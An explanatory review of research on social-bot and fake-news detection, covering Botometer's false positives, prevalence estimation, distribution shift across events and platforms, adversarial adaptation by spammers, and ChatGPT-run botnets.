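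In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts were those of US and German politicians, declared bots, and a mixed set that Botometer's makers had labelled. ROC-AUC was 0.85 overall, but 0.93 for separating US politicians from bots and only 0.77 for separating German politicians from the same bots.

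In data resampled so that bots made up 15% of accounts, Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76 gave a precision of about 59% and a recall of about 20%. When the German politicians were the only human accounts, these fell to 24% and 10%.

The scores were also unstable, because Botometer bases them on an account's latest 200 tweets. Over the three months, 27.2% of the declared bots scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians. Researchers who repeated a study a few weeks later could therefore have counted different accounts as bots.

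Version 4 performed better, but its training data included 1,374 accounts from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's collection and 698 from Botwiki. Training on known mistakes is a sensible way to fix them, though good results on those accounts no longer show how well the tool works on others.

### Inspecting the flagged accounts

Politicians and declared bots are unusual accounts. To find out how many flags in a real study are correct, somebody has to look at the flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil did this for two studies and cite two checks by other teams:

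| Where the accounts came from | Flagged accounts inspected | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| People tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| People tweeting about masks during the pandemic | 29 | 0 |
| People tweeting about vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

For their first check, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's analysis in May 2019. Of 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, 51.8% scored above the threshold that had earlier flagged 9.9%. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined when each one tweeted, which apps it used and how it interacted with others.

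They found no bots among the 109 accounts. More than 20% of the accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave any such account a score close to the maximum. Long inactivity was another common reason for a high score. Six accounts had sent at least one tweet through a game app.

The fivefold rise since 2017 is probably due largely to the change of version. Keller and Klinger collected their data while version 2 was in use, and the later recalibration changed what a score of 0.76 meant. Gallwitz and Kreil may therefore have inspected a rather different group of accounts from the one Keller and Klinger counted.

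Their best guess, that no bots followed the parties, also goes too far. Even with none found among the 109 flagged accounts they inspected, up to about 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or some 7,000, could be bots. They also did not inspect any unflagged accounts. They assume that bots are at least as common among flagged accounts as among unflagged ones, but a tool that gives dormant humans very high scores could give a busy bot a lower one.

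The second check is stronger because the original researchers shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of them, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the other 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors, nurses and scientists using their own names. The remaining five were automated but harmless, including one that posted research jobs. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, only 16 of the 132 flags (12%) would have been correct.

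### Can people recognise a bot?

In *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, a case study of 206 million tweets about COVID-19 from 27 million accounts, Beskow and Carley (2020) labelled a random sample of 200 accounts by hand and used it to test several detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, 73% of the accounts Botometer flagged had been labelled as bots (its precision), but it flagged only 6% of the labelled bots (its recall). Its ROC-AUC was 0.475, slightly worse than chance. Bot-Hunter, their own detector, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 73%.

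Their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that they labelled about 84% of the sample as bots, so a precision of 73% is no better than picking accounts at random. In the mask study in the table above, by contrast, the inspectors checked 500 random accounts, both flagged and unflagged, and found no bots.

Both studies used tweets about the pandemic, so most of this gap probably comes from what the inspectors counted as a bot. Beskow and Carley consider an account that posts almost only retweets very likely to be automated, while the researchers in the mask study regarded such hyperactive users as people. Bot-Hunter may also have done well partly because its makers supplied the labels.

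The sample also looks unrepresentative. Bot-Hunter flagged about 66% of it, based on the published figures, but only 42% of the accounts in the whole stream. Across tools and thresholds, the estimated share of bots on a given day ranged from about 25% to 48%.

It is easier to confirm that an account belongs to a person than to rule out a bot. An account belonging to a surgeon with a hospital web page is almost certainly real. But purchased followers often post next to nothing, so they look the same as abandoned accounts. Political parties might plausibly buy fake followers, and the nearly silent accounts among the 109 could have been purchased or abandoned. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment in which people failed to recognise coordinated bots.

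Twitter's staff could see more than outside inspectors, including the internet addresses that accounts connected from. Yoel Roth, who worked on the platform's integrity, said on Twitter's blog that he had checked accounts that outsiders suspected, looking for automated or fake ones. "The number was zero," he said. Twitter had an interest in reporting few bots, but Roth's check used this extra information.

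### How Botometer's makers replied

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, argue that Gallwitz and Kreil judged the tool by the wrong definition of a bot. Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, while Gallwitz and Kreil labeled some accounts human even though they automatically reposted material from other services. Cresci and colleagues also object that social media teams often run public figures' accounts, which makes those accounts a poor test of how Botometer classifies ordinary users.

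The point about definitions is fair but explains few of the errors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians Botometer flagged at the 0.76 threshold and found automation in one account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The objection about public figures does not apply to the party followers or the people who tweeted about vaccines, whom Gallwitz and Kreil selected at regular intervals from lists of flagged accounts.

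Cresci and colleagues are more convincing when they reject the claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", because Gallwitz and Kreil tested only one detector. Cresci and colleagues also mention studies that led platforms to remove malicious bots.

The two sides give fairly similar practical advice. *Social Bots* (2023), a later guide to using Botometer, recommends labelling some accounts from the discussion under study and training a classifier on them, but says this is often not feasible. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also want researchers to check flagged accounts by hand. But they disagree with *Botometer 101*'s suggestion to compare distributions of scores instead of counting accounts above a threshold, because they found that groups with the same share of bots can have different distributions.

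### Can flagged accounts be used to estimate prevalence?

Gallwitz and Kreil also make a theoretical objection, that counting flagged accounts to estimate prevalence is circular. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should flag an account only if

*p* × (probability of its features if it is a bot) > (1 − *p*) × (probability of its features if it is human)

where *p* is the prevalence. The best threshold therefore depends on *p*, which is what the researchers want to find out. If they expect many bots, they will choose a low threshold and find many.

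This is a good argument against reporting the raw count. But Gallwitz and Kreil go further and conclude that such tools are useless for estimating prevalence unless bots and humans hardly overlap. That doesn't follow, because a simple correction exists if the error rates are known. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the flagged share of all accounts is *s* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so

*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

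Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The formula works at any threshold where *r* and *f* differ and requires no prior guess about prevalence.

In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's resampled data, for example, 15% of the accounts are bots. Botometer's precision and recall at the 0.76 threshold imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, and it would flag about 5.1% of the accounts, a third of the true share. Correcting for the false-positive rate and the 20% recall gives the true share: (5.1 − 2.5) / (20 − 2.5) ≈ 15%.

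Error rates from one group of accounts may not apply to another. When the German politicians were the only human accounts, recall was about 10% and the false-positive rate about 5.6%. Applying those rates to the same 5.1% would give a prevalence of minus 11%.

The party followers are an even clearer case. The flagged share must lie between the false-positive rate and recall, so at least one of the two was 51.8% or higher. The inspection suggests it was the false-positive rate. That rate would then be about 20 times as high as in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's combined data, although both studies used the same version and threshold in the same spring.

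Researchers could measure the error rates by labelling a random sample of the accounts they are studying. But that sample would already give an estimate of how common bots are, which the classifier could only make more precise. The sample would also need to be large if bots are rare. The labels would have to be reliable too, which is the hardest condition to meet because inspectors have found anywhere from 0% to 84% bots in similar discussions.

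### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to withdraw, accusing the company of understating its number of bots. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users.

Varol (2022), a member of the original Botometer team, showed in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* how much such a figure depends on what one counts. Using archived tweets and the version of Botometer that needs only profile information, Varol got three estimates from the same data:

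- 8.6%, counting only accounts that still existed
- 16.5%, using each profile as it was at the time of the tweet
- about 20%, assuming that every account deleted since then was a bot

None of these contradicts Twitter's figure. Twitter's daily users included people who logged in only to read, whereas Varol's data came from tweets. If half the daily users tweeted and all the bots were among them, 8.6% of the tweeting accounts would be 4.3% of the users. Twitter also counted false and spam accounts, and it allowed many kinds of automation that Botometer would classify as bots. Varol's estimates are uncorrected counts of flagged accounts, so false alarms could make up much of them.

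Outsiders could not check Twitter's estimate because they did not have its list of daily users or its internal data on them. The company acknowledged that the true number could be higher. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before any court had ruled on the question.

### After the data closed

Twitter (now X) ended free data access for researchers in the first half of 2023. Botometer had used that access to fetch each account's recent tweets. Since then, the Botometer website has offered only an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023.

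Cresci and colleagues point out that the change hurt researchers much more than bot operators, who can run accounts through ordinary phones without using the data service. Reddit also restricted free access, and Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have started programs to do this, but they provide much less data than researchers used to get, and the application process is strict and opaque. Newer networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon are more open but have far fewer users.

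Anyone can still open and read a few hundred profiles on X, but free access no longer allows researchers to draw a large random sample of accounts and run a detector on it. This makes finding out how often a detector is right about the accounts now on the platform much harder than it was in 2019. Recent work reflects these limits. In 2026, for example, Qiao and colleagues tested their detector on Twitter datasets from 2020 and 2023.

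## How does accuracy change with new events, topics and platforms?

Accuracy usually falls when a detector classifies posts about events, or from platforms, that were missing from its training data. Published losses range from almost nothing to more than 40 points. Much of this variation depends on what the training and test data have in common, especially publishers and stories.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

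Let *x* be the detector's input, such as the words of a post, and *y* the correct label. The joint distribution of the two equals both of these products:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*)

*Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The change can come from the inputs, how common each label is, or what the label means, and several of these can change at once.

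The inputs, P(*x*), change when people start writing about something else. Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, contrast fake videos about COVID-19, which often contain false health advice, with those about the war in Ukraine, which contain invented battlefield reports. A perfect rule for telling fake from genuine would work on both. But a classifier trained only on the pandemic videos has had no chance to learn how the rule applies to a war. (Publishers may also change their writing on purpose to escape detection.)

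Prevalence, P(*y*), changes from one event to the next. In three collections of short news videos, Lang and colleagues found that 79% to 98% of the events were lopsided, with more than four fake videos for each genuine one or the reverse. The events average only five to nine videos, so some of this is chance. If fake and genuine items each look the same as before, a simple correction exists. For a prevalence of *p* in the training data and *p*′ in the new data,

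new odds = old odds × [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a detector trained on data that are half fake gives a video an 80% probability of being fake, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 20% of the videos about an event are fake, the odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If 80% are fake, they rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. This adjustment is difficult for an event that has just begun, because nobody knows what share of its videos are fake.

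The probability of a label given the text, P(*y* | *x*), changes when the same words come to deserve a different label. For example, a rumour that fact-checkers list as unverified may later turn out to be true. If articles are labelled using ratings of their publishers, P(*y* | *x*) can also change when an unreliable outlet starts to produce reliable news.

Yee (2025) argues in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation* that communities judge misinformation by their own informational preferences, which change over time. If so, a fixed training set of any size would go out of date, so Yee favours sampling new data continually. Even then, Yee concludes, the models would be at most a kind of recommender system, not literal truth detectors. This argument is stronger for labels such as "misleading" than for invented events, because a report of a shooting that never happened stays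 false whatever a community prefers.

### Old rumours and new ones

Researchers measure the effect of such shifts by splitting the same dataset in different ways. A time-ordered split trains on earlier items and tests on later ones. An event-disjoint split puts all items about an event in either the training set or the test set.

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, fine-tuned BERT to separate rumours from other posts in four widely used datasets. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A near-copy is a test post that differs from some training post by at most about 20 characters.

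| Dataset | Posts | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered split | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 742 | 0.879 | 0.529 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter16 | about 410 | 0.915 | 0.472 | 31% | 7% |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 0.848 | 0.737 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo (Chinese) | 4,664 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 14% | 4% |

When the test posts were newer than the training posts, BERT did about as well as guessing on the two small Twitter datasets. Its accuracy fell by 11 and 4 points on the two larger datasets.

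The near-copies account for little of this difference. Under the random split of Twitter15, BERT classified 137 of 149 test posts correctly, or 92%, including all 35 near-copies. Excluding the near-copies, it classified 102 of 114 correctly, or 89%. Under the time-ordered split, it classified 57% correctly. Most of the advantage of a random split therefore probably comes from test posts that share a story with the training data but not the exact wording.

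The small drop on Weibo may be misleading. In that dataset and in Twitter16, the rumours and the other posts come from periods that don't overlap, so Mu and colleagues had to order each class by date separately. A classifier could still infer the label from words typical of a period.

PHEME covers only nine events, few enough to test BERT on each one after training it on the others. BERT's F1 in this test was 0.707, close to the 0.737 from the time-ordered split given how much F1 varied between events.

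Even a time-ordered split does not fully prevent a language model from using later information. Mu and colleagues point out that BERT was trained after these posts appeared, so its training text may have included later information about the same stories. The problem is larger for newer models, whose training text is more recent.

### Graphs that include the future

Graph detectors can also use future information. Many link two articles if the same users reposted both, and researchers usually build the graph from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. During training, the model then has access to reposts that would not yet have happened in live use.

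Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage in *Revisiting Fake News Detection* by training on the earliest 70% of the articles in FakeNewsNet and building the training graph only from reposts made before the cut-off date. The F1 scores of existing graph-based detectors fell by up to 8.6 points.

DAWN, the paper's own method, lost very little performance. It relies on a pattern that should hold at any time: people who repost an article very quickly tend to repost only fake or only genuine news. "Quickly" meant within 30 minutes for political stories and within five for celebrity stories. DAWN gives less weight to links from late reposts. Its F1 was 0.898 on the political stories and 0.930 on the celebrity ones, compared with 0.847 and 0.857 for the next best method. The political result is less certain because that dataset has only 597 articles, with about 120 in the test set.

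### When does the passage of time matter?

Horne and colleagues found much slower decay. They trained a random forest on two weeks of articles from February 2018 to separate 16 mainstream publishers from 16 unreliable ones, using 197 features, mostly of writing style. They then tested it every week until November. The classifier remained useful, though its ROC-AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 over 38 weeks, meaning that the share of pairs of one mainstream and one unreliable article that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 6% to 13%.

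However, the same publishers appeared in training and testing, and each article took its label from its publisher. When Horne and colleagues held out ten publishers, ROC-AUC averaged 0.86 from the start, and for the worst choices of publishers it was around 0.40. Changing the publishers lowered ROC-AUC about as much as 38 weeks of news did. This loss doesn't show up in a time-ordered split with the same publishers on both sides, which also helps to explain why Verma's time-ordered test on ISOT still gave an F1 of 0.977. It can also be hidden in an event-disjoint split if the same publishers cover the events on both sides.

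Accuracy can fall much faster when people label each article separately. *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied articles that experts at the Chinese platform WeChat had labelled this way. A neural network trained on headlines from March to September 2018 was about 90% accurate on other headlines from the same period, but only about 70% accurate on those from the following weeks. Recognising a publisher's style probably helped less here, and headlines contain little else that remains useful once the stories change.

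How demanding a train-test split is therefore depends on where the labels come from. The most revealing test uses new publishers if the data are labelled by publisher, and new stories if they are labelled by story.

### Short videos

Recent work on short videos often uses FakeSV, a collection of about 3,600 videos from Chinese platforms. *Mining the Social Fabric* (2025) describes its two standard splits. The time-ordered split uses the earliest 70% of the videos for training and the latest 15% for testing. The event-disjoint split uses 80% of the data for training and the other 20%, which covers different events, for testing.

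Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T3SVFND*, compared several detectors on both:

| Detector | Accuracy, time-ordered | Accuracy, event-disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| FANVM | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| SV-FEND | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| T3SVFND (their own) | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4, not trained on the dataset | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The trained detectors did worse on unseen events than on later videos, although the event-disjoint split gave them more training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some hoaxes circulate for a long time, so the later videos include events from the training part. GPT-4 was not trained on either training part, and its accuracy was only one point lower on the unseen events, so those test videos were probably not much harder in themselves.

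*CEVA* (2026), a newer video detector, uses only an event-disjoint split, to prevent a model from scoring well by remembering near-duplicate footage.

### Other platforms and languages

Accuracy falls further when detectors are tested on another platform. Lang and colleagues trained five published detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, using all six combinations of FakeSV, FakeTT (English videos from TikTok) and FVC (older English videos from YouTube). Accuracies were between 48% and 63%. Labelling every video fake would have been 59% accurate on FakeTT and FVC, and 50% accurate on FakeSV.

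SV-FEND was 53.5% accurate on FakeSV after training on TikTok videos and 57.3% after training on YouTube videos. Both results are more than 20 points below its accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' event-disjoint test. Missing comments may explain some of the loss, since SV-FEND uses viewers' comments and *Mining the Social Fabric* notes that FakeTT, the TikTok dataset, has none.

The test can't separate the effects of language, platform, period and subject, because several of these changed together. Training on videos in the same language did not clearly help. Lang and colleagues' own basic model was 56.6% accurate on the YouTube videos after training on English TikTok videos, and 63.9% after training on Chinese ones. But the version trained on Chinese videos had a lower macro F1 (0.496 against 0.559), so it probably gained its accuracy by labelling most videos fake.

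### What is different about a live stream?

Even a time-ordered split is an easier test than a live stream, because it usually assumes that every label is available as soon as the training period ends. On a working platform, somebody has to check each story first, which can take days or weeks. If checking takes *d* weeks and the operator retrains every *w* weeks, the newest labelled stories in the model are between *d* and *d* + *w* weeks old. For example, if checking takes three weeks and the operator retrains every four weeks, those stories are always three to seven weeks old.

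A new post also comes with little context. *Combating Fake News* (2019), a survey, describes the resulting trade-off. Only the content is available at first, and waiting for readers' responses may make the detector more accurate, but the story spreads in the meantime. Tests of graph detectors often avoid this problem. In Kim and colleagues' data, the political articles had an average of about 430 reposts each, and the test included every repost up to the end of the test period. Kim and colleagues' finding about quick reposts suggests that the first few carry useful information, but DAWN's scores depend on late ones as well, so they do not show how well it would work in the first half-hour. (Some newer benchmarks control for timing. *LiveFact* (2026), for instance, sorts the evidence about each event by date, using a three-day window.)

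The hardest problem may be that the detector's flags help determine its future training data. If moderators check only flagged posts, they never label the fakes that the detector misses. Suppose 100 fake posts resemble earlier hoaxes and 100 are of a new kind, and the detector flags 90 of the first group and 5 of the second. The moderators will confirm 95 fakes, about 95% of them of the old kind, although half of the fakes on the platform are new. Retraining on these labels will mostly reinforce patterns the detector already recognizes. Its precision may also stay high, so the operator could easily overlook the problem.

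Choosing which posts to label from user reports reduces the detector's influence on the labels, but the sample then depends on what users report. In the WeChat study, experts labelled only articles that readers had reported, so a fake story that no reader found suspicious could not enter the data.

### Periodic retraining

The simplest remedy is to retrain the model regularly on recent data. Horne and colleagues did this every week, using the latest two, four or eight weeks of articles or everything collected so far. After 38 weeks, ROC-AUC was up to 0.08 higher with retraining than without it, enough to cancel the decay. Eight weeks of data worked almost as well as the full history.

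The best span of training data may depend on the model. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) tested detectors month by month on false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil, training them either on a fixed six months of data or on a set that grew each month. The choice made little difference for one of the two language models tested, but the other gave less consistent results.

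Horne and colleagues could easily retrain weekly because they labeled each article by its publisher's rating, which was available as soon as the article appeared. They did not test whether retraining also helps with unseen publishers, so the loss of 0.08 on those may remain.

Where each article needs its own verdict, fresh labels are harder to get. Wang and colleagues used WeChat readers' reports as a substitute:

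1. They trained a program to predict the experts' label from what readers had written when reporting an article.
2. The program labelled 22,981 newer articles that had reports but no expert label.
3. A second program learned which of these labels to keep, by checking whether adding them improved accuracy on a validation set.
4. They trained the detector on the experts' labels and the selected new ones.

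Using readers' complaints raised accuracy on later articles from 74.7% to 82.4%, and the share of fake articles detected from 58% to 75%. These complaints seem to change less over time than the news does, which would explain why a program trained on old reports still worked on new ones.

Accuracy was still about eight points below the roughly 90% achieved on articles from the training period. Even this gain is probably somewhat overstated. The newly labelled articles came from the same weeks as the test articles, so the detector could learn from stories published after the ones it had to classify. A live detector would also have to wait for the reports.

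### Drift detection

Instead of retraining on a fixed schedule, an operator can monitor the detector and replace the parts that stop working. Horne and colleagues tested a version of a method called Dynamic Weighted Majority. Each week, it does the following:

1. It measures how well each decision tree classified the week's articles.
2. It reduces the weight of trees that did badly.
3. It removes any tree whose weight has dropped below a threshold.
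4. It trains replacements on recent articles, with more emphasis on those that the old trees got wrong.

The trees then classify the next articles by weighted vote. This worked nearly as well as retraining the whole forest and needed much less computation, though it adapted slightly more slowly.

The method requires correct labels for the latest articles, so it detects drift late when labels arrive late. Monitoring only the inputs avoids this delay. Lang and colleagues compared datasets using maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates how far apart two distributions are without using labels. The three video datasets differed more from one another than each did from a copy of itself with heavy artificial noise added. A measure like this could warn an operator that P(*x*) has changed, but it can't show whether accuracy has fallen. It would also miss a change in what the label means if the posts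 looked the same.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a model on new items before anyone has labelled them. Zhang and colleagues' T3SVFND is trained both to classify videos and to fill in words hidden from their text, using the sound and images as clues. The second task needs no labels because the hidden words are the answers. When new videos arrive, the program hides 15% of their words and adjusts the part of the model that combines text, sound and images so that it fills them in better. It leaves the final classification layer unchanged, then classifies the videos with the adjusted model.

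This raised accuracy on videos about unseen events from 77.6% to 80.9%. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because Zhang and colleagues tried different settings on one of the test sets.

Lang and colleagues' method, RADAR, is designed for larger shifts. For each new video, it finds similar recent videos that the model classified confidently. It adjusts the model to make its internal representation of the new video more like those of the similar videos, and combines the model's predictions for all of them into a provisional label for further training. Across the six pairs of datasets, RADAR was 63% to 68% accurate, 3 to 8 percentage points higher than the same model without adaptation. Detectors are still far more accurate on unseen events from a platform they were trained on.

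Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident. In the TikTok-to-Douyin test, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 64.7% when the videos were randomly mixed, but accuracy fell to 52.4% when they arrived one event at a time, as they might during breaking news. This is probably because most videos about an event have the same label, so the model can become more confident by giving nearly all of them the same answer. RADAR did better, at 65.8%. But it also assumes that confident predictions are more likely to be correct, and without new labels it cannot account for fact-checkers later confirming a claim they once called false.

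## What happens when the people being detected adapt?

Operators of bots and spam accounts tend to keep whatever escapes detection and drop what gets caught. Because of this adversarial change, a detector that is never updated will usually catch fewer of these accounts over time. Ordinary distribution shift, such as a change in news topics, happens whether or not anyone runs a detector, and may make classification easier or harder.

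A detector can catch a smaller share of accounts over time even if the operators know nothing about it. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 spam accounts, 500 each of two designs. A detector catches 90% of the first design and 20% of the second, or 55% overall. The platform removes the flagged accounts, and the operator replaces them by copying the survivors, 89% of which have the second design. The same detector now catches only 28% of the accounts, and 21% after another round. Publishing the detection rule would speed this up, but the operator can already see which accounts survive.

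Genuine users have no reason to change their behavior, so the false-positive rate stays the same while recall falls. If 5% of all accounts were spam and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, its precision would drop from 37% to 18% over the three rounds.

In their reply to Hays and colleagues, Cresci and colleagues argue that detectors need constant updates to their data and methods when the people being detected adapt. But the most useful new examples would be the accounts the detector missed, and those are the hardest to find and label.

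### What does it cost to change a feature?

A detector is harder to evade if its features are difficult to change. Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, rated 24 features by how well they resist evasion. Sixteen were rated low, four medium and only four high.

Researchers tested four published detectors on 2,060 Twitter accounts that they had identified as spammers by their malicious links. The best detector missed about a quarter of these accounts and the worst about 40%. The researchers' own detector caught 85%, with fewer false alarms. It used ten new features covering an account's position in the network, its neighbours, its timing and its use of automation.

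A rough order of features, from cheapest to most expensive to change, is:

- Wording, which a language model can change in seconds for almost nothing.
- Profile details, since anyone can edit a description and vendors sell followers.
- Timing. A single account can easily post at ordinary hours, but accounts that promote something together often need to act at about the same time.
- Account age, because nobody can make a new account old. (Some operators do control old accounts, however.)
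- Social ties with real people, which depend on what those people decide to do.

### Successive generations of spambots

Bots can even form social ties with genuine users. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes 991 automated accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts had detailed profiles, stolen photos and thousands of followers and friends, most of them genuine users. They posted a few ordinary tweets a day, but they all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes.

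The researchers called such accounts "social spambots" and studied two more groups, which advertised a phone app and products on Amazon. All three groups are in the cresci-2017 dataset. The researchers left these accounts and several simpler kinds alone for years, then checked how many Twitter had suspended:

| Accounts | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|
| Bots that sent scam links | 99.0% |
| Purchased followers | 73.5% |
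| Spammers from the data of Yang, Harkreader and Gu | 8.6% |
| Social spambots, Rome election | 4.6% |
| Social spambots, phone app | 3.8% |
| Social spambots, Amazon products | 0% |

The Amazon spambots, which Cresci and colleagues present as part of a new generation of social spambots, were created in 2011 on average. The scam bots, nearly all of which Twitter caught, were created in 2014 on average. The difference in suspensions therefore seems to come from how the accounts behaved, and simple bots were still in use after sophisticated ones appeared.

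People also struggled to recognise the social spambots. The researchers paid 247 people to classify accounts one at a time. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided the result. The majority was right about 91% of the older spambots, which advertised jobs, and 92% of the genuine users, but only 24% of the social spambots.

The next table shows how several methods did on two of the social spambot groups. Botometer was then called BotOrNot. The last column gives the false-positive rate in the Rome test.

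| Method | What it examines | Recall, Rome | Recall, Amazon | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | single accounts | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot | single accounts | 21% | 95% | 8% |
| Yang, Harkreader and Gu | single accounts | 17% | 41% | 14% |
| Miller and colleagues | clusters, mostly by text | 36% | 31% | 30% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish (modified) | clusters, by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% | 6% |
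| Digital DNA | similar sequences of actions | 97% | 86% | 2% |

The detector that had caught 85% of spammers in 2013, trained on its original data, caught 17% of one group of these bots and 41% of the other. BotOrNot did well on one group but failed on the other. The two methods that worked on both groups compared the behaviour of different accounts.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models make it easy to give every bot its own wording. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appear to have used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. They named the botnet "fox8" after one of three suspicious websites it promoted. They found it because some of the accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals.

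Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They posted a balanced mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, along with stolen selfies. Botometer gave nearly all of them human-like scores, so its recall was close to zero.

Yang and Menczer then tried a tool from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, meant to recognise machine-written text. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets and compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts. The best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84.

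That score comes with many false alarms, even though it looks respectable. The bots' average scores had a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 48.6 and 9.7 for the humans. If both followed bell curves, the chosen threshold of 52.7 would catch 97% of the bots and wrongly flag about 34% of the humans. Those rates give an F1 of 0.84 on balanced data, which matches the reported figure.

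The same method flagged 815 (41%) of a random sample of 1,986 active accounts from May 2023. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. They could not definitely attribute any of those accounts' posts to a language model. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets; "Thank you" scored over 60. The live result was therefore only slightly worse than the benchmark figures implied, given how rare such bots probably were.

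The botnet may also be unrepresentative of others, because the researchers could find it only because its operator was careless. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) had already noted that nobody has a systematic way to survey what AI-driven spam bots can do.

### Are newer bot detectors better?

Detectors that train on the fox8 accounts do much better. TRACE-Bot, the 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, was 98.5% accurate on a dataset of these bots and the same human accounts. It combines three kinds of information:

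1. From the profile, it takes details such as follower counts, the account's creation date and its description.
2. From the account's activity, it makes a string of letters, one for each original post, retweet or reply. It then compresses the string with a standard program, which shortens repetitive strings more than varied ones.
3. From the tweets, it takes the scores of two detectors of machine-written text.

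Profile information alone was as accurate as the full TRACE-Bot system. Activity alone gave 88% accuracy, and the tweet scores alone gave 82%, with an F1 of 0.835. That F1 is almost the same as the 0.84 that Yang and Menczer got with a different text detector in 2023, so TRACE-Bot's high accuracy doesn't mean that machine-written tweets have become easy to recognise.

The result for profiles is hard to interpret because the human accounts came from four datasets collected years before the bots. A classifier may tell the two groups apart partly by collection date. The random split also puts members of the same botnet in both the training and test data, so the test measures how well TRACE-Bot recognises known botnets.

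That task doesn't seem to require a new kind of detector. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of BotRGCN, the graph method from 2021, reached 97.4% after training on the same data.

Wang and colleagues claim strong robustness against advanced bot strategies, but their robustness tests varied only the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to humans. The bots in these tests never changed their behaviour in response to the detector. Changing the ratio to three bots per human in the training data was enough to lower precision on the fox8 dataset from 98% to 83%.

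The detector by Qiao and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence, since it did well on what appears to be the same dataset after training only on older ones. But its training data came from four standard bot datasets, so it may have included some of the same human accounts.

### Does machine-written mean false?

Some researchers hoped to catch fake news by recognising text written by a language model. This works only if honest writers don't use such models. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested authorship and truth separately in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry identifies text by measurable features of its style.

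After further training for each task, Grover, a language model with a built-in detector, distinguished machine-written articles from human ones with 94% accuracy. It was 95% accurate even when only about 1% of an article came from a machine.

To test whether the detector could recognise falsehood, the researchers used Grover to answer questions about news stories and labelled each answer true or false. They then added the answers to the articles and tested whether the detector could identify the false ones. Its accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that advantage came from false answers tending to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%.

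The detector did even worse on human-written articles in which the researchers had reversed a few statements. It was 53% accurate with two changes and 65% with six or ten.

One volunteer who judged the machine-written answers without looking anything up had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the exact difference is uncertain, but it makes sense that outside evidence would help. The study's main argument is that identifying the model doesn't distinguish honest writers from dishonest ones if both use the same model. The models tested are old, but this argument doesn't depend on how well they write.

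A detector can learn to treat machine authorship as proof of falsehood if all the machine-written news in its training data is fake. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on genuine human-written news, fake human-written news and fake news written by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the detectors recognised 98% to almost 100% of the machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

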